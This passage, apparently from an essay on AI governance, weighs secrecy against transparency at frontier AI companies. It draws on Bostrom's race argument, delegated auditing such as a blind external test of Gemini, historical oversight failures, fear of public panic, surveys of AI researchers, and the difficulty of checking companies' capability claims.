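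Governments used to learn about new technology partly by helping to create it. The US government helped fund and develop many earlier technologies, according to CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*, whereas private companies hold the critical information about frontier AI.

Legislators could get this information in confidence, but they would find it hard to act on. A member of Congress who votes for an unpopular law has to explain why, and cannot do so if the reason is secret. Voters also cannot tell whether a member who did nothing had a good reason.

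Some companies accept part of the argument. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* supports requirements to publish safety frameworks and system cards, partly because they would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is needed. Such support makes it harder for competitors to call the requirements too burdensome, though a company may also support a mild rule to avoid a strict one.

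### Bostrom's case against full openness

Publishing can help attackers, but Bostrom's 2017 paper focuses more on how it affects competition between developers. When he wrote it, most leading AI companies still published much of their research.

He expected openness to be mostly good in the short run, because it lets more people use existing technology at little cost. Over the medium term, it may also discourage investment, since a company earns less from an idea that everyone can copy. He thought a single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, but he could not say what a general rule requiring openness would do.

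Bostrom thought publication had a serious long-term drawback, because it could leave developers of extremely advanced AI less time to make it safe. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished model safe. If it leads by nine months, it can do the work and still be ahead. If publication has cut its lead to two months, a less careful competitor will overtake it four months before it finishes. A safety measure that makes a model slower causes the same problem. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely one of them will skip the safety work.

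A closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI and keep the benefits. If developers expect to share in each other's success, they also have less reason to hurry. Bostrom still judged that closer competition would probably increase the danger overall, but he did not think all openness had this effect.

| What developers reveal | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's judgement |
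|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risks | Outsiders can improve them and other developers can use them | Other secrets may leak | Good |
| Goals, values and governance | Builds trust between competitors | – | Generally good |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Society can prepare | May intensify the race | Mixed |
| Science and code | Spreads the benefits | Removes the leader's chance to pause | Less risky early than late |

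His argument against publishing code therefore does not justify withholding a safety test or a record of an incident. Capabilities are the mixed case, and Kokotajlo and Ball wanted companies to disclose them. In a mathematical model of an AI race published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger increased when teams knew more about each other's progress. A team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks.

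Secrecy preserves a leading company's option to pause only if the company is willing to pause and its competitors do not already know roughly how far it has progressed. OpenAI paused some work in 2026, so such willingness is plausible. But the leading companies have released models of similar strength within months of one another, so the leader's head start may be short.

### Letting someone else see the evidence

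One compromise is to give officials or auditors the full information and give the public a summary. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a proposal for a deal between the United States and China on safe AI development, discusses separately who should see research secrets, data centres and experiments, and how soon. An inspector might see an experiment as it happens, and the public might hear about it a year later.

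*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026), a position paper, points out that institutions have long governed experts whose reasoning they could not fully inspect, by relying on outside checks and the ability to revise decisions. But when a patient trusts a drug regulator, many other people are watching the regulator too. Scientists can read published trial results, and doctors can report side effects once the drug is on sale. If the regulator makes a serious mistake, somebody will probably notice, whereas an internal model has no outsiders watching it in this way.

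Technology may make inspection easier to accept. In August 2026 AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights, using questions that Google could not see. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot weakens the objection that independent testing requires a developer to hand over its model. However, some of the method depended on trusting Google, and AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence. The public learned how the test worked but did not get a safety score.

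An overseer may also come to depend on the company it oversees, as METR's worries about future access showed. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just spent months running a project to inform the public about AI risk, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Requiring the company to justify each removal instead would help.

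Officials may not understand what they are overseeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and key officials did not know how powerful Boeing had made a new piece of flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Even a well-informed overseer may be unable to warn the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies and knew the answer was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying why. The public found out in June, when journalists published documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden.

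These failures suggest some conditions for delegating oversight of frontier AI. The overseer needs its own experts and the right to choose which records to examine, and the company should not be able to end that access. The overseer should be free to say that a company has refused a request or made a false public statement, even when it cannot reveal the evidence. If the full records become public after a fixed number of years, people can judge the overseer as well as the company.

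Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote after the summer's hacking incidents that the public had no way to know what it was not being told. An overseer that met these conditions could at least tell the public that something was being withheld, though it would not disclose everything.

### The fear of causing alarm

Bostrom describes a disagreement over who should hear about AI capabilities. Some technocrats fear that a wide public debate would produce "more heat than light" and cite Europe's arguments over genetically modified crops. Supporters of direct democracy answer that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who have interests of their own.

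Fear of panic is a poor reason for secrecy in most emergencies. Enrico Quarantelli, an American sociologist who began studying panic in the 1950s, found that people in disasters rarely flee blindly. More often they look for relatives and help strangers. They are most likely to flee blindly when they think their last way out is closing. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials' fear of panic could do harm, partly by making them withhold information that people need.

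Incomplete information can cause alarm too. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 144,000 people left the area, far more than he had intended to leave, and many later cited confusing information as one reason.

Most people who hear AI news have nowhere to flee and nothing urgent to do, unlike people near a fire or a reactor accident. Financial markets are a more serious worry. If a model could break into banks, customers might reasonably rush to withdraw their money before others did, and the rush itself can make a bank fail. That risk could justify warning banks before the public, as US officials reportedly did over Mythos, but only by as long as the banks need to prepare.

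In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as misinformation. So people can take in an alarming claim and still worry about other problems. But reading headlines in a survey is much milder than learning that a company has hidden a real danger.

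Companies may also call it panic when voters disagree with them. A voter who learns about an unreleased model and wants a strict law may be wrong, but voting for that law is an ordinary part of democracy. The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent months hearing about frightening possibilities and still let gene splicing go ahead.

### What AI researchers think of the public

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked each person to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Public misunderstanding of AI was the main worry for 5.4%. Only 0.1%, about four people, named the lack of public involvement in AI governance. Each person could name only one main worry, so the others did not necessarily oppose public involvement.

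But another summary of the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), says that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they were more willing to consult people about using a technology than about which research to do. They also tended towards what social scientists call a deficit model, which *Communications of the ACM* explains as the assumption that people distrust AI because they know little about it.

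The survey gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. In a 2023 survey, 36% of the British public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. More information might narrow that difference, but some people may expect the benefits to go to others. Most of the researchers also worried that the benefits would be unequal.

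Researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to think the public worried too much about risk. They may know something reassuring or be defending their own work. The survey provides little evidence about frontier developers, because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations and only about 4% of the people invited were included in the results. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views will become harder to hear as secretive companies take over more of the field.

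### Claims that are too good to check

Companies can also mislead the public by exaggerating. An impressive story about an unreleased model can attract investors, customers and staff, and a frightening one may too, because it implies that the model is powerful. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 7% of researchers in companies named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% in universities.

Mossel (2026) argued in *The Refutability Gap* that claims that language models can derive new science are not scientifically rigorous, because nobody can properly try to refute them. Outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether it contained the answer. They cannot repeat an experiment if the company keeps changing the model. And they cannot tell how much a person helped if the company does not publish the conversation that led to a result.

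Some evidence from after Mossel wrote in January 2026 answers part of his objection. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes. If a problem was really open, the model had no published solution to copy. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the model drew on unpublished work, which is what Buckmaster suspected in the Navier–Stokes case. Tech Policy Press adds that outsiders are much less able to check claims in engineering, biotechnology and defence.

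Dismissing every claim that a company has an interest in making would be a mistake, and so would accepting them all. The warnings about AI hacking proved to be more than advertising in July 2026, when Hugging Face found a real intruder. But Woit disputed OpenAI's October claim about the Standard Model once he saw the text.

A company can exaggerate what its model can do and play down how badly it behaves, sometimes in the same announcement. Readers therefore cannot correct for bias by adjusting every claim in the same direction. They need to know how many times the company tried, how often the model failed and how much help it had from people. They also need someone independent of the company's choosing to repeat at least some of the tests.
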